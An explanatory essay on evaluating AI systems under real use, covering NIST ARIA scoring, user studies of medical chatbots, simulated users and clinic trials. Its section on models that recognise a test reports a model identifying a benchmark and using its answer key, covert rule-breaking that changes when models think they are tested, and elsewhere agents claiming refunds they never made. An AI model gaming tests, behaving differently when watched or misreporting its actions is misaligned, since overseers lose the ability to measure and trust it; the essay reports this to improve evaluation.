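The training that protects participants also changes how they use the system. *CIRCLE* recommends telling them about the system's known faults in plain language. A teacher who has just been told about these faults will probably check quizzes more carefully than one who received only a login by email. The trial then comes closer to measuring efficacy (how well the system works under favorable conditions) than effectiveness (how well it works in ordinary use), and it may underestimate how common over-reliance will be.

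### Copying the system as users meet it

Once evaluators know what to measure, they need a faithful copy of the system. *How should evaluators test AI systems (as opposed to models)?*, guidance that Singapore's AI Safety Institute (AISI) published in July 2026, lists what the copy should include. Evaluators should reach the system by the same route as users, with the same tools, connected services and filters on input and output. They should reproduce its memory and any earlier sessions that could affect its answers. They also need to isolate the copy so that a test can't affect live services.

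A shop that uses an AI agent to answer customers and issue refunds needs to test it with the shop's real returns policy and a dummy payment service that sends back the same kinds of messages as the real one. The dummy service should also sometimes fail or return garbled data, as real services do. If the agent remembers earlier chats, the test customer needs a chat history, because someone who writes "it's broken again" is much easier to help when the agent has a record of last month's complaint about a kettle.

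Singapore AISI recommends scoring both the result and how the agent reached it. If the agent has a fixed procedure, evaluators can check that it called its tools in the right order. For a more open-ended agent, this check would penalise good solutions that took another path, so evaluators should instead check the final state, such as whether a customer received the right refund. They should also compare what the agent did with what it told the customer, because an agent can announce a refund that it never made.

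No universal pass mark exists for such a system. Singapore AISI suggests that evaluators name failures that are unacceptable regardless of the average score, and retest until those failures no longer occur. For everything else, they can compare the system with its previous version, human performance or similar systems.

Two parts of this advice, access and memory, are harder to follow than they look. The guidance gives an API, a connection between programs, as an example of realistic access, but most customers use the product through a screen. An API test of the meal planner from the barbecue example would return the full allergy warning, so evaluators would not see that the app cuts it short. Memory is a problem because an agent that remembers the first test run starts the second under different conditions. Evaluators have to restore the same saved history before every run, which keeps the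 runs comparable but excludes whatever would have built up over weeks of use.

### FRAME's panels

Few schools or shops can afford to recruit hundreds of testers for each system they consider. The Forum for Real-World AI Measurement and Evaluation (FRAME), based at Virginia State University, proposes to do this for them. *Real-World AI Evaluation* describes a "testing sandbox" in which thousands of remote participants work through realistic tasks with commercial AI systems. The software would log whether they used the AI, how many steps they took, and whether they overrode its advice or went back to their old way of working. Participants would also report where they got confused and what they did about it.

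FRAME plans to run the same tasks as scripted chatbot sessions without people. Human reviewers and a language model would then label the scripted sessions and the panel's sessions with the same scoring guide, giving four combinations of session type and labeller. If human reviewers label the two types of session differently, people's behaviour is a likely reason. If reviewers and the language model label the same session differently, the difference comes from the scoring. Without all four combinations, evaluators could mistake a quirk of the automated judge for an effect of real use, a risk that was clear in the dispute over ChatGPT Health.

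The tasks would be harmless stand-ins for sensitive work. For example, a transport company might want to know which steps in routing and customer notification could run without a dispatcher. FRAME would recreate the workflow from the company's description, without access to its internal data, and could recruit dispatchers to work through it. Companies would pay for such trials, but the university's policies would govern the methods and publication.

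This paper, from March 2026, describes FRAME's design but reports no findings. It leaves the exact formulas for FRAME's measures to later work. The sandbox was still in development, and the thousands of participants were only planned. Even a panel that large would lack some of the pressures of a job. For example, a dispatcher in the sandbox can reject the AI's route and spend ten minutes on a better one without making any lorries late.

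### The NIST ARIA pilot

NIST's ARIA pilot used a similar design on a small scale and has produced results. *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)* (Amironesei, Godil and colleagues, 2025) reports that five organisations submitted seven text chatbots, each built for one or more of three scenarios.

| Scenario | What an ordinary user wants | Real risk that the scenario stands in for |
|---|---|---|
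| TV Spoilers | Information about a series, but nothing that happens after a chosen episode | Easier access to dangerous or private information |
| Meal Planner | A meal that fits a diet, allergy or preference | Worse service for some groups of people |
| Pathfinder | A travel plan | False information stated confidently |

Every application went through three levels of testing: scripted prompts, red teaming and field testing. The TV script had three prompts, all about the sitcom *Friends*, with a ban on anything after episode 22 of season 4. The Pathfinder script had five, about a weekend trip from Gaithersburg, Maryland, to Baltimore, including how the plan should change if one traveller used a wheelchair.

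For example, red teamers tried to get driving directions from San Diego to Honolulu. Field testers practiced by chatting about any topic they liked, then asked about TV series, meals and trips they chose themselves.

Schwartz, Waters and colleagues (2024) explain in *The Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA) Program Evaluation Design Document* that an application broke the rules if it released prohibited content or withheld permitted content. A TV chatbot therefore could not pass by refusing every question.

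The *NIST Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA) Pilot Evaluation Plan* (Schwartz, Fiscus and colleagues, 2024) had testers use one common interface that hid which application they were talking to. It also required that NIST could reset each application to the same starting state, and it allowed applications to adapt to a user only within one session. These rules made the sessions comparable, but they excluded the memory across sessions that Singapore AISI wants evaluators to reproduce, so the test would not catch a meal planner that forgets a user's allergy from one session to the next.

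Seven annotators labelled 508 dialogues. NIST did not tell them which level a dialogue came from, although an attack is often easy to recognise. Labelling took a lot of judgement, and in the labels NIST lists as non-calibrated, annotators answered "unable to determine" in 111 of the 741 cases where they considered whether an application had broken its rules. Red teamers and field testers also filled in questionnaires about their own sessions.

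#### How the scores work

Greenberg, Hall and colleagues (2025), in *Branching Out*, published scores for three of the applications, one per scenario. These scores draw on 196 sessions and on questionnaires from 51 red teamers and only 19 field testers. The method is a "measurement tree", which starts with individual answers and summarises them step by step. NIST converts each answer to the 0-to-10 risk scale and combines the answers to each question. It then combines the questions into an annotator score A and a user score U for each level of testing. The score for a level is their average, and the overall score R is the highest of the three levels:

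$$S_{\text{level}}=\frac{A+U}{2},\qquad R=\max\left(S_{\text{script}},\,S_{\text{red team}},\,S_{\text{field}}\right)$$

For the TV application in field testing, A was 3.58 and U was 5.00, so

$$S_{\text{field}}=\frac{3.58+5.00}{2}=4.29$$

Scripted prompts involve no users, so there the annotator score stands alone.

| | TV Spoilers | Meal Planner | Pathfinder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scripted prompts | 2.29 | 6.30 | 0.72 |
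| Red teaming | 3.55 | 3.39 | 2.88 |
| Field testing, annotators | 3.58 | 3.56 | 3.06 |
| Field testing, users | 5.00 | 2.03 | 1.67 |
| Field testing, combined | 4.29 | 2.80 | 2.36 |
| Overall | 4.29 | 6.30 | 2.88 |

Each published overall score equals the highest of its three level scores, which matches the stated method. NIST's slides, *ARIA Participation and CoRIx*, use the same rule in a worked example. The highest score came from field testing for the TV application, the script for the meal planner and red teaming for Pathfinder. An evaluator who had used only one level would therefore have missed the worst result for two of the three applications. NIST warns against comparing the applications because each had a different task.

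Taking the maximum suits a risk score because good results at two levels can't hide a bad one at the third. Averaging the levels would have lowered the meal planner's score from 6.30 to 4.16. But the maximum tends to pick out whichever level had bad luck. If an application's true score is 3 at every level, and each measurement has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 1, the highest of the three measurements will average about 3.85. The pilot's scores have no error margins, so nobody can say how much of each overall score is luck. Greenberg and colleagues warn that small samples produced the high answers behind the meal planner's 6.30.

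#### What the scores contain

The answers behind the TV application's scores don't support the apparent finding that ordinary use revealed a risk of spoilers the script had missed. When asked whether the application broke its rules, annotators gave it 5.00 on the script and 3.26 in field testing, so by this measure ordinary use went better. Field testers themselves gave it 0.0 for revealing spoilers, the lowest possible risk. They may have missed some, since a person who hasn't seen the later seasons can't always tell that a remark gives something away.

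The users' score of 5.00 came from questions about whether the application was helpful, complete and satisfying. If NIST spread the seven possible answers evenly over its scale, 5.00 is the middle answer. The five questions scored 5.00, 5.00, 5.00, 1.67 and 0.0, and NIST took the median. If it had used the mean, 3.33, the field-testing score would have been 3.46, slightly below the red-teaming score, and the overall score would have fallen from 4.29 to 3.55.

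Annotators also answered more questions about the field tests than about the script. All three applications scored about 7.4 on one of the extra questions, about superfluous information, so it raised their field-testing scores without distinguishing between them. On the five questions common to both levels, the TV application's annotator score was 2.29 on the script and 2.88 in the field. Most of the apparent gap between scripted and ordinary use therefore came from asking different questions.

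The meal planner's gap remains on the same five questions, with scores of 6.30 on the script and 2.84 in the field. Greenberg and colleagues suggest that users may have missed problems that annotators noticed, that the application may handle isolated scripted prompts badly, or that the script may not resemble the way people plan meals. Users' oversights could explain why they gave the field tests a lower score than annotators did, but not why the annotators also found less risk in the field dialogues than in the scripted ones.

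The script's wording makes the other two explanations plausible. Several of the eight prompts open with phrases like "Ok, thanks" or "Actually, this is what I meant", which make sense only mid-conversation. One asks for hamburgers and hot dogs "the more raw, the better". A person planning dinner would explain what they meant if the answer was odd, which a script can't do. But eight prompts are too few to be conclusive.

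Many of these difficulties arose because NIST decided which questions would count towards the score after the testing was over. For future evaluations, it intends to match the questions to what it wants to measure while designing the test, as *CIRCLE* recommends. It also plans to work on error margins and on giving some questions more weight than others.

### What a stand-in task can show

NIST uses stand-ins because some tests would be unethical or dangerous to run directly. For instance, it won't test applications with people's private data, but it can test whether they filter out facts about fictional characters. Schwartz and colleagues describe this as removing the "what" of a risk and keeping the "how". The subject becomes harmless, but people still try to extract the information in the same way.

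Since 1996, NIST has tested speaker recognition on recorded telephone conversations as a stand-in for uses such as voice access to a bank account. The stand-in is convincing because recognising a voice takes much the same ability in both settings.

Spoilers are a weaker substitute for dangerous biology when testing what a chatbot refuses, because refusals depend heavily on training and developers put far more effort into blocking weapons advice than plot twists. A chatbot that reveals who marries whom in *Friends* may still refuse to help make a toxin. An application built for the TV scenario may also withhold spoilers but answer dangerous biology questions, because its filter may work only for television.

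The design document leaves each round of evaluation to establish how well a scenario represents its real risk. The pilot's scores can't establish this because they don't measure the real risk. A direct check would run a group of systems through both tests, with the dangerous one under secure conditions, to see whether the systems that leak more spoilers also leak more hazardous information. The meal planner stands in for unequal treatment of different groups, but its published result is a single score for all users, which can't show differences between groups.

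Stand-ins are more useful for learning how conversations go wrong. The TV scenario can show whether a limit set in the first message still holds after twenty more, which phrasings get around it, and whether users notice when it fails. These findings are more likely than a leak rate to apply to other subjects. A stand-in can also stop reflecting what it represents. *Real-World AI Evaluation* gives the example of treating how often a chatbot's output passes a safety filter as a measure of safe behaviour in use.

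In September 2026, NIST published the *ARIA Evaluation Planning Manual*, which describes the components of an evaluation like the pilot. Other organisations can use it to plan tests of their own applications. They will face the same choices about questions, averages and stand-ins, which the pilot shows can easily alter a headline score.

### Models that recognise a test

A copy of the system with real people and sensible tasks can still mislead if the AI model behaves differently in tests. In March 2026, Anthropic reported a case involving Claude Opus 4.6 on BrowseComp, a web research benchmark. *The Evaluation Differential* (Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues, 2026) recounts that the model inferred from the oddly specific questions that it was taking a benchmark, identified it, found the answer key and used it.

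Recognising a test can raise a model's score, and in a safety test it can hide a problem. OpenAI and the evaluation company Apollo Research studied covert behaviour in models, such as secretly breaking rules. When the researchers suppressed a model's reasoning about whether it was in a test, covert behaviour increased, and when they introduced such reasoning, it decreased. This is stronger evidence than a correlation because the researchers changed the reasoning themselves.

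Models commonly show signs of recognizing that they are being tested. Anthropic examined its models' internal activity and found such signs in about 26% of SWE-bench Verified problems and 16% of a destructive coding test, but in under 1% of real conversations whose users had agreed to the analysis. Models sometimes also state the suspicion explicitly. According to Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.7, a report on the model's abilities and risks, this happened in roughly 9% of the transcripts from one alignment evaluation.

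These percentages come from different tests and methods, so they don't form a trend. They also measure recognition, and a model can recognise a test without changing what it does. Vishwarupe and colleagues therefore define the quantity of interest by behaviour alone. They call it the evaluation differential:

$$\mathrm{ED}=P_T-P_D$$

P is the rate of some behaviour, such as deceiving the user. P_T is its average rate in situations that resemble a test, and P_D is its average rate in situations that resemble ordinary use. The differential between P_T and P_D is specific to each behaviour, so a model can have a large differential for deception and none for arithmetic.

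In their worked example, a model schemes in 5% of test cases, and its developer wants to claim a rate of at most 10% in use. If other evidence puts the differential at −20 percentage points, the rate in use is

$$P_D=P_T-\mathrm{ED}=5\%-(-20\%)=25\%$$

and the claim is false although the model passed the test. Other claims hold up better. If a model did something dangerous in a test, it remains true that it can do so. A statement about how often it happens in ordinary use is weaker, because the differential may be unknown.

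Running more of the same tests doesn't help. Suppose one model behaves well every time in test-like situations and never in ordinary ones, while another behaves well half the time in both. Averaged over equal numbers of each situation, both models score 50%. You can see only from separate scores that the gap between situations is 100 percentage points for the first model and zero for the second.

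To estimate the differential, evaluators take n tasks and present each in two forms. One has the usual marks of a test, such as a benchmark's layout and a tidy, self-contained question. The other imitates ordinary use, perhaps with a longer conversation and a less precise request. They keep the model version and the scoring rule the same, run each form several times, and average the differences:

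$$\widehat{\mathrm{ED}}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(\bar{s}_{i,T}-\bar{s}_{i,D}\right)$$

Here s̄ is the average score for task i in each form. Vishwarupe and colleagues recommend asking independent raters to guess which form is which, to learn which cues reveal the test. Evaluators can then remove those cues one at a time and see which of them change the model's behaviour. If nobody can construct a believable everyday version of a task, evaluators should report the differential as undetermined.

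The difference can be large even when recognition plays no part. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, studied sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. It found a gap of 24 percentage points between prompts phrased as questions and prompts phrased in other ways. A script of only neat questions could therefore misjudge a system that people mostly address in statements. A field test in which people choose their own words would help reduce this problem.

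The number of runs needed depends on how common the behaviour is. With 200 independent runs in each form, rates of 5% and 25% differ by 20 points, with a 95% margin of error of about 7 points either way. Serious failures are usually much rarer. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 1 in 1,000 under test to 2 in 1,000 in use, evaluators would need roughly 23,500 runs in each form.

The everyday version is also staged. If the model recognises this, it will behave much as it does in the test, and the estimated differential will be too close to zero. Evaluators can reduce this risk with a shadow run, in which the system processes live cases without affecting them, because the inputs then come from ordinary use.

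## Testing with real users and with simulated users

A system that behaves the same in tests and in use may still help little if people describe their problem badly or ignore sound advice. To measure how much it helps, researchers can give the same tasks to an AI model alone, to people who have the model, and to people who don't. The difference in results between the two groups of people estimates Δ, the benefit of having the system. The difference between the model alone and the people using it shows how much their interaction improves or worsens the results.

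*ChatBench* (Chang, Anderson and Hofman, 2025) applied this design to 396 multiple-choice questions about mathematics, physics and moral reasoning from MMLU, a standard benchmark. Answering alone in free text, GPT-4o beat the much smaller Llama-3.1-8b by an average of 25 percentage points. When people used the models to answer the same questions, the gap shrank to 9 points, or to 5 if they had first tried the question themselves. Someone comparing the models by their benchmark scores would have overestimated how much more GPT-4o helped these users.

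The gap between the models shrank partly because users caught some of the weaker model's mistakes and partly because they left out information the stronger model needed. The benchmark assumes that a user asks the question almost word for word, gets an answer and submits it, but only 34% of conversations went that way. The models still helped people who tried a question first. After they used a model, 54% of their wrong answers became right and 10% of their right answers became wrong, although some people would have caught their own mistakes on a second look.

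### The Oxford study

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026), a larger study of medical advice, had a less encouraging result. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios about common conditions. In one, a student gets a sudden, severe headache at the cinema. The doctors revised each scenario until they agreed on the right course of action, on a five-point scale from self-care to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors, who didn't know the intended answers, then listed the conditions that could explain each case. Any condition on their combined list counted as relevant.

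The researchers recruited 1,298 adults in the UK between August and October 2024 and randomly assigned them to four groups. Three groups each used a chatbot running a different model: GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, which searches the web before it answers. The control group could use whatever they would normally use at home, mostly a search engine or a trusted site such as the National Health Service's. Each participant worked through up to two scenarios, chose a course of action and named all the conditions that had influenced the choice. This gave 600 responses per group. The researchers also gave the models the scenarios and questions directly.

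| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone names a relevant condition | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Model mentions one in conversation with a user | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| User names one in the final answer | under 34.5% | under 34.5% | under 34.5% |
| Model alone picks the right course of action | 64.7% | 48.8% | 55.5% |
| User picks the right course of action | under 44.2% | under 44.2% | under 44.2% |

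On their own, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases on average. People using them did much worse, and also did worse than the control group, whose odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times those of the chatbot users (95% confidence interval 1.45 to 2.13). Odds are successes divided by failures, so if 33% of chatbot users succeeded, about 46% of the control group would have. The groups did not differ significantly in choosing the right course of action. About 43% of all participants chose correctly, and people in every group tended to underestimate how urgent the case was.

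The fall from 94.9% to under 34.5% probably exaggerates the practical loss. An answer counted as correct if it included any relevant condition, and wrong ones carried no penalty, so the scoring favoured long lists. Participants named only 1.33 conditions on average, and a model may well have listed more than a person would bother to type. The question of what course of action to take has a single correct answer and matters more to a patient. On that question, the loss was about 20 points for GPT-4o and small enough to be due to chance for Llama 3.

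Bean and colleagues also checked whether an ordinary benchmark would have predicted the results. They took 236 medical exam questions about the same conditions from the MedQA benchmark and compared each model's score with its users' results on the matching scenario. The two were largely uncorrelated. In several cases, a model answered more than 80% of the exam questions correctly while fewer than 20% of its users succeeded.

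### Where the knowledge was lost

The figures for GPT-4o allow a rough accounting. Let K mean that the model names a relevant condition when it gets the whole scenario, M that it mentions one in conversation with a user, and F that the user's final answer contains one. If the model only mentions relevant conditions in cases it could also solve alone, then

$$P(F)=P(K)\,P(M\mid K)\,P(F\mid M)+r$$

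Here r is the share of cases in which users named a relevant condition that the chatbot had never mentioned, because they knew it anyway or found it elsewhere. P(K) is 94.7%. P(M | K) is 65.7% divided by 94.7%, or about 69%. The final success rate was under 34.5%, so

$$0.947\times0.694\times P(F\mid M)+r<0.345$$

Since r can't be negative, P(F | M) is at most 0.345/0.657, which means users took up at most about 53% of GPT-4o's correct mentions. If users who got no correct mention still named a relevant condition one time in five, r would be about 7% and the limit would drop to 42%. The mention rate has a margin of error of 6.2 points, so the limit could also be as high as 58%. Either way, about as many correct answers were lost after the chatbot mentioned a relevant condition as before.

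To see what went wrong before that point, the researchers read 30 conversations, one for each combination of model and scenario. In 16 of them, the user's first message left out important information, and the user added symptoms later in only 7 of those. One person with the gallstones scenario didn't say where the pain was, how bad it was or how often it came. Several users asked narrow questions, such as whether stress could be the cause, which limited what the chatbot was likely to suggest.

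The models also made mistakes. In two cases, a model gave a correct answer and then added wrong ones when the user supplied more detail. In two others, a model focused on a minor term in the user's message, such as "Saudi Arabia". One model recommended a partial US phone number and the Australian emergency number in the same conversation.

Two people described the same brain haemorrhage to GPT-4o in similar words. One received advice to seek emergency care, and the other to lie down in a dark room. Only the person who got the right advice had mentioned that the headache came on suddenly, although Bean and colleagues present the difference in advice as inconsistency. Sudden onset is an important warning sign, and a doctor would have asked about it.

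Users left out relevant conditions that the chatbot had mentioned because they struggled to tell which suggestions were relevant. The chatbots suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, and only 34.0% of these were relevant. Of the conditions in users' final answers, 38.7% were relevant, little better than picking from the chatbot's suggestions at random. One user said they made a choice because the AI had seemed confident. Others did well, including one who steered Llama 3 back to the right answer after it misread the symptoms of a kidney stone.

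In Chang and colleagues' study, more of the accuracy was lost before the answer reached the user. They looked at more than 300 conversations in which people using GPT-4o got a question wrong that the model always answered correctly on its own. The model had given the correct answer in only 36% of these conversations. In the rest, it gave a wrong answer or no clear one, often because the user had asked a slightly different question. The right option in a multiple-choice question is easier to recognise than the right condition among several plausible ones.

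If missing information is a large part of the problem, a chatbot that asks more questions should help. *SymptomAI* (2026) tested this with 13,917 Fitbit users who described their own symptoms. Researchers randomly assigned them to five versions of an assistant, and results were worse when the assistant didn't ask questions. But they judged the assistant's list of possible diagnoses, so the study is evidence about P(M | K), not about whether users act on what they read. It also had no control group without AI. *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (2026) had no such group either, since all three of its groups used the same app with different instructions to the AI.

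### Whether the Oxford result still holds

All three models in the Oxford study date from 2024, and today's are far better. As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have published a repeat of the study with models released this year. In the University of Oxford's *New study warns of risks in AI chatbots giving medical advice*, Rebecca Payne, the study's lead medical practitioner, said AI "just isn't ready to take on the role of the physician". The study's data can't support that claim about current models. Bean and colleagues call their results a lower bound on performance and say it is unclear whether better benchmark scores would help users.

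More medical knowledge alone would not have helped much. If GPT-4o had named a relevant condition in every scenario and nothing else had changed, its users' success rate would have risen by less than 2 points. To help users much more, a newer model would have to be better at getting information from them and presenting its advice. It may well be better at both, but exam scores can't show that. The disputed tests of ChatGPT Health can't either, because no patients took part.

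Studies with models from mid-2025 show that people can gain a great deal from using them. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave difficult written and computer-based biology tasks to 57 people with little experience in the field. Those with access to several leading models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). The models alone often did better still, so these users did not get the full benefit of the models. In practical laboratory work, however, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) reports no gain on its main outcome, although there were some gains on one task.

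*Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology* describes a trial with 68 students. Those with a language model put the correct diagnosis first in 77.5% of cases, compared with 32.4% for those without one. In a case of granulomatosis with polyangiitis, a rare inflammation of the blood vessels, 85.3% of the students with a model diagnosed it correctly, compared with none in the control group.

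I suspect the control groups explain much of the difference between these results.

People in the UK can find good advice about common conditions on the health service's website, so a chatbot has little room to improve on it. A student faced with a rare disease, or a beginner with a specialist's problem, has no source of advice that is as easy to use. The students also had enough training to describe a case properly and judge the answer.

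Another objection is that the Oxford participants were acting. They felt no pain or fear, and earned £2.25 whether or not they chose well. Acting could have made the task easier, because the scenario listed the symptoms in plain words, while a sick person has to notice them. It could also have made the task harder, because a sick person can answer follow-up questions that the scenario doesn't cover. The control group was acting too, which makes the comparison fairer, but only the chatbot groups had follow-up questions to answer. The researchers also replaced 98 participants because the chatbots had failed to respond in time. That makes sense in a study of advice, but it leaves out the effect of outages on patients.

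The participants also had little practice, since each completed at most two scenarios. People who use a chatbot every day may learn what to tell it and when to doubt it. To measure this, researchers need to follow both the chatbot users and the control group over many tasks, because the control group improves with practice too. Suppose the chatbot users improve from 34% to 44% over ten scenarios while the control group improves from 46% to 52%. Only 4 of the chatbot users' 10 points would then come from learning to use the chatbot, and they would still be 8 points behind the control group.

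There is little evidence on whether practice helps people use language models. Almost all the medical students had used the models before, but they also had medical training, so it is impossible to tell how much that experience helped. Some of Zhang and colleagues' participants worked on their tasks over two months, and the models alone still often beat people who used them. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, which ran for more than a month, people who used the models more did no better. But people who are struggling may ask for more help, so this result doesn't show that practice is useless.

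### Simulated users

Studies like these are slow and expensive, so many developers use simulated users instead. The tester gives a language model a goal, some facts about the person it should play, and rules such as keeping messages short. A program passes messages between this simulated user and the system being tested until the conversation ends, and a fixed rule or another model scores the result. Some researchers also train the simulator on messages from real users, because ordinary chat models have learned to write like assistants.

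Bean and colleagues repeated their experiment with GPT-4o playing every patient. They told it that it had no medical knowledge, should use everyday language and must not invent symptoms. Over 300 conversations, the simulated patients named a relevant condition in 60.7% of cases, compared with under 34.5% for real people, and chose the right course of action in 57.3%, about the same as the models alone. The simulation therefore reproduced part of the loss in naming conditions but none of the loss in choosing what to do.

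The simulated patients also varied too little. Each of the 30 combinations of model and scenario had ten conversations, and in 26 combinations the simulated patients chose the right course of action either every time or never. If ten people each had an even chance of being right, all ten would get the same result only about once in 500 attempts. Running one model ten times with the same prompt is more like asking one person ten times than asking ten people. A model also keeps its medical knowledge when told it has none. The simulation didn't reliably show which scenarios people would find hard, either. Its scores only weakly predicted real users' choice of action and didn't predict how often they named a relevant condition.

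Customer service shows a similar pattern. In τ-bench, a widely used benchmark, a simulated customer asks an AI agent to change a flight or return an order, and a program checks whether the airline's or shop's database ends up in the right state. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compares 31 simulators with 451 people who played the customers across all 165 tasks. The agent succeeded in 63.6% of tasks with people. It did better with most general-purpose simulators, succeeding in up to 77.8% of tasks.

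The simulated users were easier to help than real people. Only 1.0% of GPT-4o's messages were short, compared with 29.0% of people's, and 49.0% were polite, compared with 15.3% of people's. Simulators tended to give their name, email address and order number at once, while a person might just ask for help with a return. People were also more likely to complain when something went wrong.

Liu, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Users, Real Differences*, found much the same in 1,000 real chatbot conversations on 16 subjects, from nutrition to job applications. Real users wrote an average of 150 words per conversation. Models prompted to play users wrote between 309 and 2,102, and included more praise and more personal details. The longest conversations came from GPT-5.2 with a persona written to suit the task, so a more detailed persona doesn't necessarily make a simulator more realistic.

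The choice of simulator can also change the score. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) kept the same agent on τ-bench's retail tasks and changed only the model playing the customer. The agent's success rate ranged from 67.0% to 75.9%. If two developers used different simulators, a difference of that size could easily be mistaken for progress.

### Checking a simulator against people

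To check a simulator, researchers have people and simulated users do the same tasks with the same system, then compare how they behave and how often they succeed. For each behaviour, Zhou and colleagues calculate

$$\text{similarity}=\frac{2\min(M,H)}{M+H}\times100$$

where M is the simulator's rate and H is the human rate. A score of 100 means the rates are equal. For GPT-4o's politeness, it is 2 × 15.3/(49.0 + 15.3) × 100, or about 48.

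For success rates, both Zhou and colleagues and Seshadri and colleagues sort the tasks by difficulty and calculate a calibration error:

$$\text{ECE}=\sum_b w_b\,\big|\,p_{\text{sim}}(b)-p_{\text{human}}(b)\,\big|$$

Here w_b is the share of tasks, or of completed attempts, at difficulty level b, and the p's are the agent's success rates with simulated and real users. Sorting by difficulty keeps errors on easy and hard tasks from cancelling out. Suppose an agent succeeds on 90% of easy tasks and 30% of hard ones with simulated users, and on 80% and 40% with real users. If half the tasks are easy, both averages are 60%, but the calibration error is 10 points.

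Seshadri and colleagues found an error of 15.1 points for participants in the United States. The error was 11.7 points for speakers of Standard American English and 20.3 points for speakers of African American Vernacular English. The agent also succeeded less often with speakers of African American Vernacular English (39.4%) than with speakers of Standard American English (50.6%). A test with only simulated users would not have shown this difference. The study also included people from India, Kenya and Nigeria, but differences in success between countries were not statistically significant.

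The method causes part of the calibration error. The researchers grouped 18 tasks by how often the agent succeeded in five simulated runs, and used the same runs as the simulator's score. An agent that succeeds 30% of the time has a 17% chance of failing all five runs, which would put the task in the 0% group. With real users, 30.8% of attempts at the tasks in that group succeeded, and some of this gap would have appeared even with a perfect simulator. Chance is less likely to explain the gap on tasks where the agent succeeded 60% of the time with simulated users but only 39.0% with real ones.

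Zhou and colleagues reduced this problem by averaging over many simulators when they sorted the tasks. They also compared separate groups of people with each other, which gives a fairer standard for calibration error than zero. The error was 8.1 points between the groups and 9.6 for GPT-4o. A simulator can therefore come close to people's success rates even though it writes very differently.

The success measure needs checking as well. People thought the agent had succeeded in 70.6% of the conversations that τ-bench scored as failures, and that it had failed or only partly succeeded in 33% of those scored as successes. Either judgment can be wrong, because the scoring program may reject a solution that suits the customer, and the customer can't see the database.

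There is also good evidence for simulators. In *SimulatorArena*, Dou, Galley and colleagues (2025) collected 909 conversations in which people got help with mathematics or with writing a document. They gave a simulator a detailed profile of each user, including what the person knew and how they wrote. They then measured how closely ratings of the AI assistants from simulated conversations agreed with ratings from real ones, using a rank correlation similar to Kendall's τ. The profiles raised the correlation from 0.61 to 0.77 for mathematics and from 0.55 to 0.70 for writing, and the simulation cost less than 3% as much as human evaluation. But the researchers extracted the profiles from the same human conversations they wanted to reproduce. A developer with a new product has no such conversations and would have to test whether profiles from other users work as well.

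Chang and colleagues avoided this problem by training a simulator on conversations about 60% of their questions and testing it on the rest. Training raised the correlation between simulated and real users' accuracy from 0.41 to 0.63 for GPT-4o and from 0.39 to 0.65 for Llama-3.1-8b. The models' accuracy without any user correlated with real users' accuracy at 0.49 and 0.61, respectively. The untrained simulator therefore predicted users' results less well than a simple benchmark did, and the trained one was clearly better only for GPT-4o.

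A simulator trained on real messages may not work well in other settings. UserLM, a model trained to write like a chatbot user, came closest to real people overall in Liu and colleagues' comparison. That comparison drew partly on the same collection of conversations as UserLM's training. On τ-bench, UserLM sometimes introduced itself as the customer service agent, and it scored 62.0 out of 100 on Zhou and colleagues' overall index of similarity, compared with 76.0 for the best simulator and 92.7 for people.

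Other researchers make simulated users more difficult. *VeriSim* (2026) adds communication problems to simulated patients, which lowered the accuracy of the medical models it tested by about 15 to 25 points. *Intent-Preserving Adversarial User Simulation for Multi-Turn Agent Evaluation* (2026) searches automatically for user behaviour that makes an agent fail while the user's goal stays the same. These are useful stress tests, but a lower score isn't necessarily more accurate. Human evaluators rated VeriSim's patients 4.05 out of 5 for realism, which shows that the conversations were believable but doesn't measure how often real patients cause such problems.

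Correcting a simulator by hand is also difficult. When Zhou and colleagues rewrote a simulator's instructions to reflect what they had learned about people, some behaviours became more realistic, but its overall similarity fell from 70.9 to 64.6 and its calibration error rose from 18 to 29 points. They recommend using simulators for broad comparisons, then having people repeat a smaller set of easy and hard tasks to check whether the agents' ranking holds. With 200 independent human conversations, a success rate of 63.6% has a 95% margin of error of about 7 points. A sample of that size is large enough to detect a simulator that inflates the rate by 14 points, but far too small to distinguish two agents that differ by 3.

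## Randomised trials inside working organisations

To learn whether an AI system improves real work, an employer can give it to randomly chosen staff while researchers compare their results with those of colleagues who work without it. Such a trial includes everyday pressures, such as a queue of waiting patients, that are missing from studies in which people play patients or customers. AI Consult, a tool that checks clinicians' notes for mistakes, has gone through a series of increasingly demanding tests at Penda Health, which runs 16 primary care clinics in and around Nairobi, Kenya. Most patients there see a clinical officer, who has a three-year diploma instead of a medical degree and treats everything from coughs to chest pain.

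Benchmarks gave good reason to expect a benefit. *Benchmarking large language models and clinicians using locally generated primary healthcare vignettes* reports that language models outscored clinicians in Rwanda on written cases by 0.7 to 0.9 points on a five-point scale.

### A button that clinicians had to press

Penda introduced the first version in February 2024. A clinician who wanted advice clicked a button in the electronic medical record and chose a type of feedback. The software then sent the visit's notes, without the patient's name, to OpenAI's GPT-4o and displayed the reply.

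*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes an early audit of 100 randomly chosen cases. Penda's own quality team scored each reply from 1 (actively harmful) to 5 (outstanding). It found no unsafe replies and gave 64 fives, 21 fours and 14 threes. The remaining visit had too few notes to score.

An audit of this size can miss a good deal. If a share p of replies is harmful, the chance that 99 replies include none is

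$$(1-p)^{99}$$

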